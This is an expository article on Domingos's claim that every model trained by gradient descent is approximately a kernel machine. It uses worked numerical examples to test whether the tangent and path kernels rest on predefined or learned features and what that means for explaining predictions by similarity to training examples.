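# Are gradient features predefined or learned from data? What the answer means for explaining neural networks by similarity to training examples

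## Prediction from features, and the claim in dispute

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the probability that the image shows a cat. It contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, and training uses examples to set their values. On the usual account, neural networks work well because training also gives them features, which are internal descriptions of the input that suit the task and that no engineer wrote down. In November 2020 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published a theorem that he took to cast doubt on this account. On his reading, a trained network predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples, and the features it uses for the comparison exist before training starts. If so, one could explain a prediction by pointing to the training examples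 that most resemble the new input. Critics object that training changes these features, so the measure of resemblance depends partly on the examples.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. When the target is a number, a common loss is half the squared difference between prediction and target, summed over all training examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture the loss as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights.

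Gradient descent is the standard way to move downhill in this landscape. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to searching for a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. Each step subtracts from every weight a small step size times the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The procedure finds a low point, though not necessarily the lowest one.

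### A model with features chosen by hand

Suppose one wants to predict a car's stopping distance from its speed *x*. The car travels on while the driver reacts, which adds a distance proportional to *x*, and then brakes, which adds a distance proportional to *x*². A sensible modeller would therefore describe each speed by the two numbers *x* and *x*². These are its features, and the rule φ(*x*) = (*x*, *x*²) is a feature map. The model is

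f(*x*) = w₁·*x* + w₂·*x*²

The right-hand side is a dot product, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The graph of f is a curve, but f is linear in the weights, which are all that training can change.

Two invented training examples give a stopping distance of 5 metres at speed 1 and 16 metres at speed 2, with speed in units of 5 metres per second. Their feature vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 4), and both weights start at zero. For squared error, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each example's feature vector to the weights. The multiple is the step size times the difference between the actual distance and the predicted distance (actual minus predicted). With a step size of 0.05, the first step adds 0.25 times (1, 1) and 0.8 times (2, 4), so the weights become (1.85, 3.45). The predictions are now 5.3 and 17.5 metres, which are slightly too high, so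 the second step subtracts a little of each vector. After several hundred more steps, the weights settle close to (2, 3), which fits both examples.

Every step only added or subtracted multiples of (1, 1) and (2, 4), so the final weights are a sum of such multiples: (2, 3) = 1 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 4). The lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 prove by induction that this holds for any fixed feature map and any number of examples when the weights start at zero.

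At speed 3, the features are (3, 9), and the direct route gives a stopping distance of 2 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 33 metres. The other route takes the dot product of (3, 9) with each training example's features and multiplies it by that example's coefficient, without using the weights.

| Training example | Features | Coefficient | Dot product with (3, 9) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1, 5 m | (1, 1) | 1 | 12 | 12 m |
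| Speed 2, 16 m | (2, 4) | 0.5 | 42 | 21 m |
| Prediction at speed 3 | | | | 33 m |

A function K(*x*, *x*′) that equals the dot product of the features of *x* and *x*′ is a kernel. A kernel machine predicts in the second way, by a weighted sum of kernel values between the query (the new input) and the training examples, plus perhaps a constant. Its coefficients are the same for every query. Kernels are popular partly because they can save a great deal of computation. For example, Hanada describes a polynomial kernel on inputs of 100 numbers that corresponds to about 10⁸ features but takes only a single dot product of the original inputs to compute.

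The other attraction is that the last column of the table splits a prediction into one contribution per training example. Here the example at speed 2 contributes 21 of the 33 metres. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) explains the appeal with the Gaussian kernel, which is largest when the two inputs coincide and falls off with distance, so the training examples closest to the query are responsible for the model's response.

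However, a dot product measures similarity only loosely, because it grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. In the stopping-distance model, speed 1 has a kernel value of 12 with speed 3 but only 2 with itself. The Stanford CS229 notes describe kernels as similarity measures but caution that "there are things wrong with this intuition".

Courtois and colleagues note that in most uses of kernel machines, a person picks the kernel beforehand and an optimisation algorithm then sets the coefficients. Hanada gives the textbook contrast with deep learning, where "a kernel is also learned", and treats the network's last hidden layer (the final set of intermediate values before the output) as the learned feature vector. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) similarly distinguish kernel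 models, which learn weights on a fixed feature map, from deep networks, which also adapt the map to the data.

### Gradient features and the tangent kernel

Domingos's argument concerns a different kind of feature, the derivative of the model's output with respect to a weight. The stopping-distance model already contains such features. Raising w₂ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 times *x*², so the derivative with respect to w₂ is the feature *x*², and the derivative with respect to w₁ is the feature *x*. In a linear model, the feature vector is the list of these derivatives.

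Any model with a differentiable output has such a list. The gradient feature of an input *x* is the vector of derivatives of the model's output at *x* with respect to all its weights, taken at stated weights *w*. In symbols it is ∇f(*x*; *w*), with the derivatives running over the weights and not over the input. A network with a billion weights has gradient features with a billion entries. (The gradient that drives training is a different vector, the derivative of the loss, though the chain rule builds it out of the gradient features of the training examples.) The tangent kernel is the dot product of two inputs' gradient features at one setting of the weights:

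K(*x*, *x*′; *w*) = ∇f(*x*; *w*) · ∇f(*x*′; *w*)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it to describe how a network's outputs evolve during training.

Two inputs have similar gradient features when a small change of the weights that alters the output on one also alters the output on the other. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, make this exact. To raise the output at *x* by a small amount ε, shift the weights along the gradient feature of *x*, by just enough to produce ε. The output at *x*′ then moves by approximately

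ε × K(*x*, *x*′) / K(*x*, *x*)

In the stopping-distance model, raising the prediction at speed 1 by 0.1 metres in this way raises the prediction at speed 2 by 0.1 × 6/2 = 0.3 metres. Raising the prediction at speed 2 by 0.1 metres raises the prediction at speed 1 by only 0.03 metres, because the feature vector of speed 2 is longer. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also use a symmetric version, which divides the dot product by both lengths. It lies between −1 and 1, and is about 0.95 for these two speeds. If the value is near zero, a small adjustment for one input barely changes the output for the other. If it is negative, raising one output lowers the other.

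This similarity depends on the model, so it can differ from the similarity a person would see. Two photographs can have nearly parallel gradient features despite sharing few pixels, or unrelated ones despite looking alike.

### What Domingos claimed

The theorem in Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) covers every differentiable model that gradient descent can train, including deep networks. With very small steps, the final output on a query equals the output before training plus a sum over training examples, where each term contains a kernel between the query and that example. The proof applies the chain rule to each small step and adds up the results. The kernel in each term is the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over the path the weights take during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network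 Generalization* (2026), which builds on the theorem, describes the tangent kernel as a measure of the similarity of the model's gradients at one instant.

Domingos concluded from this that deep learning, like other learning methods, relies on predefined features. In his view, these features are "the gradients of a predefined function", and the network uses them for prediction through dot products, as other kernel machines do. He wrote that gradient descent only selects features from this space for use in the kernel. In *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"* (2020), an interview with his own department, the Allen School, he said more bluntly that "there is not much representation learning going on inside these networks". He thought researchers should therefore look for better learning algorithms than backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in deep networks.

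He allowed that knowledge could enter the kernel through the architecture, the fixed plan of a network's layers and connections. A convolutional network, for example, is designed on the assumption that an object stays the same object wherever it appears in the image. But the designer supplies that knowledge before training begins.

The same result seemed to make neural networks easier to interpret in two ways. The first concerns the weights, which had looked meaningless but on this view are a compressed record of the training set. Domingos described them as a superposition of the training examples, with each example represented by its gradient. In the stopping-distance model, for example, the weights (2, 3) are the two training examples' feature vectors, scaled and added. In the Allen School interview, he explained the idea with arithmetic. Instead of working out 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9, one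 can add 5, 7 and 9 first and compute 3 × 21, which gives the same answer. The three numbers are "superposed" in the 21. Similarly, a network need not store a million training images and compare each of them with the query, because one pass through the network gives the same result as making all the comparisons.

The second part concerns how to explain a single prediction. People had already tried to interpret networks by finding training examples near the query, using Euclidean distance or another simple measure chosen for convenience. Domingos held that the path kernel supplies the "exact space" for this comparison and also shows how closeness in that space affects the output. If he is right, the last column of the stopping-distance table has a counterpart for every deep network.

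### Two meanings of "data-dependent"

The objection is that gradient features depend on the training data. The formula that turns an input and a set of weights into an output is fixed before training, but its gradients depend on the weights at which they are evaluated, and training sets those weights from the data.

Nothing in this contradicts the theorem. Domingos's definition of a kernel machine, in the slides of his talk *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, allows the kernel to be "predefined or learned", so a network could be a kernel machine in his sense and still have learned its kernel. The dispute is over the further inference that a network's features are predefined because it is a kernel machine. Jacot and colleagues, whose kernel Domingos uses, had already pointed out that a network's output is not linear in its weights, and that its tangent kernel therefore varies during training.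 They proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "data-dependent", which can mean that a feature depends on the input *x* or that it depends on the training set. Every useful feature depends on the input. For example, *x*² is 1 for speed 1 and 4 for speed 2, but nobody would say the modeller's features were learned for that reason. A feature depends on the training set if different training examples would have given the same input a different feature vector. The feature *x*² does not, because the square of 2 is 4 whatever the training examples are. Only dependence on the training set is in dispute.

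A network with three weights is enough to show this. Its input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), its single hidden unit computes h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its output is a·h. The derivatives of the output with respect to a, b₁ and b₂ give the gradient feature (h, a·x₁, a·x₂). The first entry is the value of the hidden unit, which Hanada would call the learned feature, so changing the hidden layer also changes the gradient feature. If the weights start at a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, the inputs P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1) initially have gradient features (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the tangent kernel between them is zero.

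Training on P and Q in very small steps, both with target 1, brings the weights to a ≈ 1.41 and b₁ = b₂ ≈ 0.71. The gradient features are then (0.71, 1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0, 1.41), with a dot product of 0.5. If we train again from the same starting weights but with target −1 for Q, b₂ ends at about −0.71 and the dot product is −0.5. The two runs differ only in Q's training label, which determines whether P and Q come out as similar or opposed. The path kernel, which adds up the tangent kernel over the whole training path, also has opposite signs in the two runs, because every term after the start is positive in the first run and negative in the second.

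Bhandarkar and Hanin derived a related effect for much larger networks of this type, which are deep and very wide but have no nonlinearities. In these networks, a single step of gradient descent gives each hidden layer's kernel an added term built from the training targets.

The difference matters in practice for explanations. In the stopping-distance model, a training example can affect a prediction only through its own coefficient and those of the other examples, because the similarities do not depend on the training set. In the three-weight network, the label on Q also affects how similar P and Q are, so anyone who explains the output on P by its similarity to Q is relying on a measure that depends partly on Q's label.

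## Why gradient descent gives a sum over training examples

Domingos's theorem takes a few lines of calculus to derive. Gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient features of the training examples, and the query's own gradient feature determines how that movement changes the output on the query. Combining these two facts lets us write the output as a sum over training examples.

### A model with one weight

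Take a model with a single weight *w*, which enters the output twice:

f(*x*; *w*) = *wx* + *w*²*x*²/2

Its gradient feature is the derivative with respect to *w*, the single number *x* + *wx*². This feature depends on the weight, unlike the features in the stopping-distance model. It is *x* at *w* = 0 and *x* + *x*² at *w* = 1.

Training starts at *w* = 0, where the output is zero for every input. The only training example is *x* = 1 with target 1.5, and the loss is half the squared error. The output at *x* = 1 is *w* + *w*²/2, which equals 1.5 when *w* = 1, so training ends there. The trained model is *x* + *x*²/2, which predicts 4 for the query *x* = 2.

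Regression on fixed gradient features gives other answers. With the initial feature, the model is a constant times *x*. The constant must be 1.5 to fit the training example, so the prediction at *x* = 2 is 3. With the final feature, and an output that again starts from zero, the model is a constant times *x* + *x*². This time the constant is 0.75 and the prediction is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The trained model's 4 lies between the two because its gradient features changed on the way from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1. (With a target very close to zero, the weight would hardly move and all three predictions would nearly agree.)

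### The derivation

Each step of gradient descent subtracts the step size times the gradient of the loss. As the steps get smaller and more numerous, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve *w*(t), where the time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. This limit is gradient flow:

d*w*/dt = −∇L(*w*)

In the one-weight model, the right-hand side is (1.5 − *w* − *w*²/2)(1 + *w*), which is the remaining error on the training example times that example's gradient feature. It starts at 1.5 and tends to zero as *w* approaches 1.

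The output on a query *x* changes over time only because the weights do. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

df(*x*; *w*)/dt = ∇f(*x*; *w*) · d*w*/dt = −∇f(*x*; *w*) · ∇L(*w*)

The next step uses the fact that the loss is a sum with one term per training example. The term for example i depends on the weights only through the output on *x*ᵢ. Let L′ᵢ be the loss derivative of that example, meaning how fast its loss changes with the model's output on it. For half the squared error, this is the prediction minus the target. Applying the chain rule again gives

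∇L(*w*) = Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(*x*ᵢ; *w*)

Substituting this into the previous line produces dot products of gradient features, which are tangent kernels:

df(*x*; *w*)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*)

At any moment, then, each training example pushes the output on the query at a rate equal to its own current error (target minus prediction, for squared error) times its current similarity to the query. For the query *x* = 2, the one-weight model gives these values:

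| Weight | Loss derivative at *x* = 1 | Gradient feature of *x* = 1 | Gradient feature of *x* = 2 | Tangent kernel | Rate of change of output at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.875 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the error has shrunk but the similarity has tripled, so a step on the training example changes the model's output on the query more than it did at the start.

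Adding up the changes from the start of training to a time T gives

f(*x*; *w*(T)) = f(*x*; *w*(0)) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*(t)) dt

with the integral running from 0 to T. For gradient flow this is an exact identity; finite steps and random batches of training data call for modified versions. In the one-weight model, we can check it by changing the variable of integration from time to weight. Because d*w* = −L′(1 + *w*)dt, the integrand −L′K dt becomes (*x* + *wx*²)d*w*. Its integral from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1 is *x* + *x*²/2, which is 4 at *x* = 2.

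In *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, Morel (2026) interprets the identity at this stage by treating the tangent kernel as an "interaction weight" that multiplies a correction from each training example. For squared error, the corrections are the training residuals, the gaps between prediction and target. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos also works out the loss derivative for a classifier that outputs the probability p of the correct class. With the usual loss, −ln p, the derivative is −1/p, so an example to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 has fifty times the weight of one at 0.5, for the same tangent kernel. If training also penalises large network weights, the penalty adds a term to the output that does not come from any training example.

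Integrating gradient flow partly supports the idea that the weights are a superposition of training examples. The change in the weights is a sum of the examples' gradient features, each multiplied by that example's error at the time. But Domingos's arithmetic analogy in the Allen School interview takes the query's factor outside the sum, which is valid only if that factor is the same in every term, as it is in a linear model.

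In the one-weight model, the corresponding factor, the query's feature, rises from 2 to 6 during training, so it cannot be factored out of the sum. Multiplying the final weight, 1, by the query's initial feature gives 2, and multiplying it by the final feature gives 6, but the model's output is 4. The trained network computes the whole sum in one pass by evaluating f at the final weights. Splitting the output into contributions requires a record of the weights and errors throughout training.

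### Two ways to write the sum as a kernel machine

The identity does not yet have the form of a kernel machine, because the loss derivative and the tangent kernel both sit inside the integral. Domingos's main route separates them. He multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel:

Kᵖ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∫ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*(t)) dt

The result is

f(*x*; *w*(T)) = Σᵢ aᵢ Kᵖ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + b

where

aᵢ = −∫ L′ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*(t)) dt / Kᵖ(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

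and b is the output before training, f(*x*; *w*(0)). The coefficient aᵢ is an average over training of the negative loss derivative, with each moment weighted by the tangent kernel at that moment. For squared error it is an average of the gap between target and prediction.

The path kernel is a valid kernel because, as Domingos notes, sums of positive definite kernels are positive definite, and an integral is a limit of such sums. The path kernel's feature vector for an input is the concatenation of that input's gradient features from every point in training.

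The other route leaves the loss derivative where it is and treats the whole integral as the kernel. This is the loss-weighted path kernel:

Kˡᵖ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∫ L′ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*(t)) dt

The output is then the initial output minus the sum of these kernel values, so every coefficient is −1. At the end of training in the one-weight model, Kˡᵖ(2, 1) = −4 and the output is 0 − (−4) = 4. With a single training example and an initial output of zero, the loss-weighted path kernel is the trained model's output with its sign reversed. The kernel is informative only when there are several training examples, because it then divides the output among them.

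### Coefficients that depend on the query

Unlike the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine, aᵢ has the query *x* in both the numerator and denominator of its formula. The tangent kernel cancels out of this formula only if it stays constant during training, as in a linear model. The coefficient is then the unweighted average of the example's error over time.

If training of the one-weight model stops at *w* = 0.5, the training example contributes 0.5*x* + 0.125*x*² to the output at *x*. The path kernel is the integral of (*x* + *wx*²)/(1.5 − *w* − *w*²/2) over *w* from 0 to 0.5, which is approximately 0.4236*x* + 0.1153*x*². The coefficient is the contribution divided by the path kernel, so it depends on *x*.

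| Query | Contribution | Path kernel | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.539 | 1.160 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.309 | 1.146 |
| −2 | −0.500 | −0.386 | 1.296 |
| −3.673 | −0.150 | 0 | undefined |
| −4.673 | 0.393 | 0.539 | 0.729 |

All five rows concern the same training example in the same training run. The error on that example falls from 1.5 to 0.875 during the run, and the coefficients for the queries 1, 2 and −2 lie between these values because they are weighted averages of the error. They differ because the weights come from the tangent kernel between the query and the training example, which depends on the query. For the query 2, the kernel triples during the run, so the later, smaller errors count for more. For −2, it shrinks to zero, so the earlier, larger errors count for more.

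For the last two queries, the tangent kernel changes sign during training. At *x* = −3.673, its negative and positive parts cancel, so the path kernel is zero. The contribution is not zero, because the negative part came early, when the error was larger. Dividing by the path kernel is then impossible, so the main form of the theorem has no valid coefficient, although the identity before the division still holds. For slightly more negative queries, the coefficient exists but is no longer an ordinary average. At *x* = −3.8 it is about −1.7, even though the model's output on the training example was too low throughout the run.

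Directly after the proof, Domingos noted that the result differs from typical kernel machines because the coefficients and the bias b depend on *x*. He argued that the coefficients still play a similar role to the example weights in older methods, since an example has a higher coefficient if the loss is more sensitive to it during learning. He also described b as a prior model, to which training adds a learned model that depends on the query only through kernels. He repeated this last point in his slides for a seminar in Lisbon in February 2024, writing that the coefficients "depend on x, but only through kernels".

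The reply is correct if "kernels" means the tangent kernels at every moment of training. Two queries whose tangent kernels with a training example are equal throughout training will have the same coefficient for that example. However, the path kernel alone does not determine the coefficient, so knowing how similar a query is to a training example by that measure is not enough to work out how much the example contributed. The queries 1 and −4.673 have the same path kernel with the training example, 0.539, but that example contributes 0.625 to one output and 0.393 to the other. In an ordinary kernel machine, equal kernel values would give equal contributions.

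Because the coefficients can vary with the query, the kernel-machine form by itself also rules out almost no functions. Given any kernel that is nowhere zero, any function of *x* can be written as that kernel times a query-dependent coefficient, which is the function divided by the kernel. The theorem is informative because gradient descent determines what each training example contributes, and the integral already gives those contributions in full before any division by the kernel.

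Two later papers raise the same difficulty. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) defines a kernel machine as having a constant bias and coefficients that do not depend on the query, and points out that Domingos's formulation meets neither condition. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* notes that the coefficients depend on the input as well as on training, and states the theorem in its integral form, without the division.

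The bias is zero in the one-weight model only because that model starts with an output of zero. A network with random initial weights usually starts with some arbitrary function of the input. This function remains in the formula as the bias, a part of the prediction that no training example accounts for.

### The path kernel when training converges

Another problem with the division appears when we train the one-weight model for longer. Under gradient flow, *w* approaches 1 but never reaches it, so full convergence takes infinite time. The table shows results for the query *x* = 2 as training proceeds.

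| Weight reached | Time | Path kernel | Coefficient | Output at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.146 | 1.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 5.60 | 0.611 | 3.420 |
| 0.99 | 1.42 | 12.39 | 0.318 | 3.940 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 19.29 | 0.207 | 3.994 |

The output settles at 4, but the path kernel keeps growing. Once the weight is near 1, the tangent kernel is close to 12, so each further unit of time adds about 12 to the path kernel, even after the model has all but stopped learning. The coefficient falls towards zero at the matching rate, because it averages the error over a period that keeps getting longer while almost no new error is added. In the limit, the formula multiplies an infinite kernel by a coefficient of zero.

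The same thing happens in any model that converges under gradient flow, for every pair of inputs whose tangent kernel converges to a nonzero value. Stopping at a finite time keeps both factors finite, but their sizes depend on when training stopped. The longer training continues after the model has fitted its data, the more closely the path kernel resembles a multiple of the tangent kernel at the final weights. It increasingly measures similarity from the period when the training examples no longer change the output.

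Using the path kernel alone to rank training examples by their importance for a prediction would therefore give most weight to the wrong part of training. The loss-weighted path kernel avoids this because the loss derivative goes to zero as the model fits its data. In the one-weight model, Kˡᵖ(2, 1) converges to −4.

### Problems with the loss-weighted kernel

The loss-weighted form needs no division and its coefficients are constants, so it seems to solve the other difficulties as well. However, a kernel must be symmetric, meaning that *x* is as similar to *x*′ as *x*′ is to *x*, and the loss-weighted path kernel generally is not.

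The stopping-distance model shows the asymmetry. The dot product between its two training examples is 6. Under gradient flow from zero weights, the errors summed over training are 1 for speed 1 and 0.5 for speed 2, which are the coefficients found earlier. The loss-weighted path kernel multiplies the dot product by minus the summed error of the second example, so it is −3 for speed 1 with speed 2, and −6 for speed 2 with speed 1. The kernel is undefined for two queries, because a query has no target and therefore no loss derivative.

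Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, tried a closely related repair. They moved only the size of the loss derivative into the kernel and left its sign as the coefficient. This gives coefficients of +1 or −1 that do not depend on the query, provided that the sign for each training example never changes during training. They note that this condition holds for the hinge loss and the logistic loss, two common classification losses. But they add that their kernel is valid only if the size of the loss derivative stays constant, because otherwise it is not symmetric. Bell and colleagues agree that a function of this kind can reproduce the model's outputs without having the properties of a kernel.

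The kernel becomes symmetric again if it includes a loss derivative for both inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use such a kernel, the loss path kernel, in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, taking it from earlier work. It is the integral over training of the dot product between the loss gradients of two labelled examples. This is a valid kernel, and its coefficients are all −1/n for n training examples when the training loss is an average. However, the sum now gives the model's loss on a labelled query instead of its output.

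In the one-weight model, suppose the query *x* = 2 has the label 4. Its loss falls from 8 to 0 during training, so the loss path kernel between the query and the training example is 8. If the label were 0, the loss would rise from 0 to 8 and the kernel would be −8, even though the two inputs and the training run are the same. Chen, Wang and colleagues use the kernel to bound how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, where labels are available, but someone explaining a prediction on an unlabelled input has no label with which to compute the kernel.

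### A kernel machine at each instant

Courtois and colleagues went through Domingos's proof line by line and found the dependence of the coefficients on *x* "difficult to interpret". They also noted that the coefficients need not be positive. They advise stopping before the division and reading the integral directly, as a comparison of the query with every training example at every moment of training. They consider this integral almost a standard kernel machine, except that its bias depends on the query and its kernel varies over time. The proof does show that the time derivative of the network is exactly a kernel machine.

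The line of the derivation that precedes the integration confirms this:

df(*x*; *w*)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*)

At a given moment, the coefficients −L′ᵢ are the same for all queries, the tangent kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and there is no bias. When the one-weight model passes *w* = 0.5, its single coefficient is 0.875 for every query. Per unit of time, the output is rising by 0.875 × 2.25 ≈ 1.97 at *x* = 1 and by 0.875 × 6 = 5.25 at *x* = 2. A moment later, both the coefficient and the kernel are slightly different.

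The trained network is thus a sum of many kernel machines, each with its own kernel. Bell and colleagues describe Domingos's result as an ensemble of kernel machines with no single combined kernel to analyse. Domingos similarly compared gradient descent to boosting, which builds a strong predictor by adding up many weak ones. In his comparison, the weak predictors are tangent kernel machines, and the loss derivatives set the weight of each training example in a given round. This view does not require dividing by the path kernel. It also allows the gradient features to change, since each round uses the features that the previous rounds produced.

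Courtois and colleagues had reservations about the form of the theorem, but they largely accepted Domingos's wider conclusion that networks interpolate between known examples. For their main evidence, they trained a U-Net, a common image-processing network, on 10,000 images to fill in a shape when given its outline. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct shape, its output scored 99.8% on test images but 51% on a much more complicated outline. A simple algorithm solves the task for every outline, so they concluded that the network had not found that algorithm and was relying on similarity to its training images.

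The theorem does not predict this failure. The one-weight model also satisfies the theorem, and after training on the single example *x* = 1 it computes *x* + *x*²/2 everywhere. If that is the true rule, the model's predictions are exactly right at any distance from the training data, including 5,100 at *x* = 100. Courtois and colleagues also trained a network with a suitable architecture on a one-dimensional version of the task. After training on sequences with 10 marked positions, it made almost no errors on sequences with 20, although small changes to the architecture stopped it from finding the exact solution. They trained the U-Net with Ranger, a more elaborate procedure than the gradient descent that their version of the theorem covers.

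The identity holds whether or not a network extrapolates. How far a trained network can extrapolate depends on how the gradient features of distant queries relate to those of the training data during training, and the theorem does not restrict that relation.

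## Versions of the theorem that hold for real training

Domingos's identity is exact only for gradient flow, which no computer can run. Real training takes finite steps, usually computing each one from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training examples. Many optimisers also adjust the step according to earlier gradients. Later versions of the theorem cover these cases. We can judge whether the results are still kernel machines by Bell and colleagues' strict definition, which requires a symmetric, positive semidefinite kernel, coefficients that do not depend on the query, and a constant bias.

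### Finite steps

Courtois and colleagues replaced the integral over time with a sum over steps. If step k has size ηₖ and starts from the weights *w*ₖ, the output after n steps is

f(*x*; *w*ₙ) = f(*x*; *w*₀) − Σₖ ηₖ Σᵢ L′ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*ₖ) + O(Σₖ ηₖ²)

The last term is an error at most on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. It arises because the formula uses the query's gradient feature at the start of each step, but the feature changes during the step. In linear regression the feature doesn't change, so the error term disappears. Otherwise, with equal steps and a fixed total training time, halving the step size doubles the number of steps and quarters each squared step size, so the bound halves.

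The one-weight model shows the size of the error. With a step size of 0.2, training on *x* = 1 gives these contributions to the output at *x* = 2:

| Step | Weight before | Weight after | Discrete formula | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.961 | 1.141 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.831 | 1.014 | 1.120 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 0.949 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
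| All later steps | 0.949 | 1 | 0.295 | 0.299 |
| Total | | | 3.50 | 4.00 |

The formula accounts for only 3.50 of the trained model's output of 4. Reducing the step size tenfold, to 0.02, raises this to about 3.95, so the error also shrinks about tenfold.

Courtois and colleagues also extended the formula to networks with several outputs. The tangent kernel between two inputs is then a matrix, because correcting one output on a training example can change a different output on the query. Both versions need the weights at the start of every step and assume that each step uses the whole training set.

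### The exact path kernel

Bell and colleagues removed the remaining error by averaging the query's gradient feature over each step while keeping the training examples' features fixed. During a step, the weights jump from *w*ₖ to *w*ₖ₊₁. The training examples' features stay fixed because the jump depends only on their values at *w*ₖ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the query's output is exactly the dot product of the jump with the query's average feature along the straight line from *w*ₖ to *w*ₖ₊₁. In the first step of the table, the average feature of *x* = 2 is 2.6, where the discrete formula uses 2. Multiplying 2.6 by the jump of 0.3 gives the actual change, 0.78.

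However, this comparison is not symmetric. In that first step, the query *x* = 2 has a similarity of 2.6 × 1 = 2.6 with a training example at *x* = 1. If we swap their roles, the similarity is 1.15 × 2 = 2.3. Bell and colleagues therefore mark every input as either a training example or not. For training examples, the kernel uses the gradient feature at the start of the step, and for all other inputs it uses the features along the line. This makes the kernel symmetric and positive semidefinite, but the similarity of two inputs depends on how they are marked. In the first step, the similarity of *x* = 1 with itself is 1 if both copies are marked as training examples, 1.15 if one is, and about 1.33 if neither is.

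Bell and colleagues keep the bias constant by setting all weights in the last layer to zero before training, so that the network initially gives every class the same probability. With any other initialization, treating the bias as constant makes the representation approximate.

Under these conditions, for any differentiable loss, each training step is a kernel machine in the strict sense, and the trained network is exactly the sum of these machines. With mini-batches, each step's sum includes only the examples in that batch. Methods that reuse earlier gradients add further terms to the jump.

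Bell and colleagues first trained a small network to tell apart three overlapping clusters of points in 100 dimensions. With 100 points along each line to approximate the integral, the kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared 1, 10 and 200 points per line. The match was very sensitive to the number of points, and a single point, which gives the discrete formula, was not enough. Both networks used ReLU, the function max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. The integral can cross such kinks, so the method does not need a perfectly smooth network.

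Although the kernel reproduced the outputs, it was a strange measure of similarity. Its values did not follow the ordinary distance between points. When Bell and colleagues used it in a Gaussian process, a method that derives uncertainty estimates from a kernel, the estimated uncertainty fell in most directions away from the training data. People usually choose kernels that make uncertainty rise with distance from the data.

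### What the exact kernel costs

For each step, the algorithm needs the gradient of every output on every training example, as well as the query's gradients at each point along the line. Suppose a network has a million weights and 10 outputs, and trains for 1,000 steps, each using all 60,000 training images. Saving the weights after every step takes only about 4 gigabytes, but the training examples alone require 600 million gradient vectors with a million entries each, which would take about 2,400 terabytes to store. Bell and colleagues avoided this by saving the weights and recomputing the gradients as needed. This takes less storage but more computing time, and it is impossible if only the final weights were kept.

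Mini-batches reduce the work because each step needs gradients only for the examples in its batch, but they also require a record of which examples each batch contained.

### A constant loss derivative

A sum of kernel machines becomes a single kernel machine if the coefficients are the same at every step, because the kernels can then be added together. But the coefficients are loss derivatives multiplied by the step size, and loss derivatives normally shrink as the model fits its data. For classifiers, Bell and colleagues solved this problem by changing which computations count as part of the model and which as part of the loss.

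A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the softmax and the logarithm count as part of the model, its outputs are log-probabilities, and the loss is minus the output for the correct class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs is then −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others throughout training. Bell and colleagues note that the argument fails if the log-softmax counts as part of the loss, or if the loss is squared error.

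Yet the training run is the same under either description. An example with a probability of 0.99 still moves the weights much less than one with a probability of 0.5. With two classes and a single logit z, the chain rule shows where this difference has gone. For an example of the class with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), there are three natural choices of output:

| Output of the model | Loss derivative | Gradient feature |
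|---|---|---|
| Logit z | −(1 − p) | ∇z |
| Probability p | −1/p | p(1 − p)∇z |
| Log-probability ln p | −1 | (1 − p)∇z |

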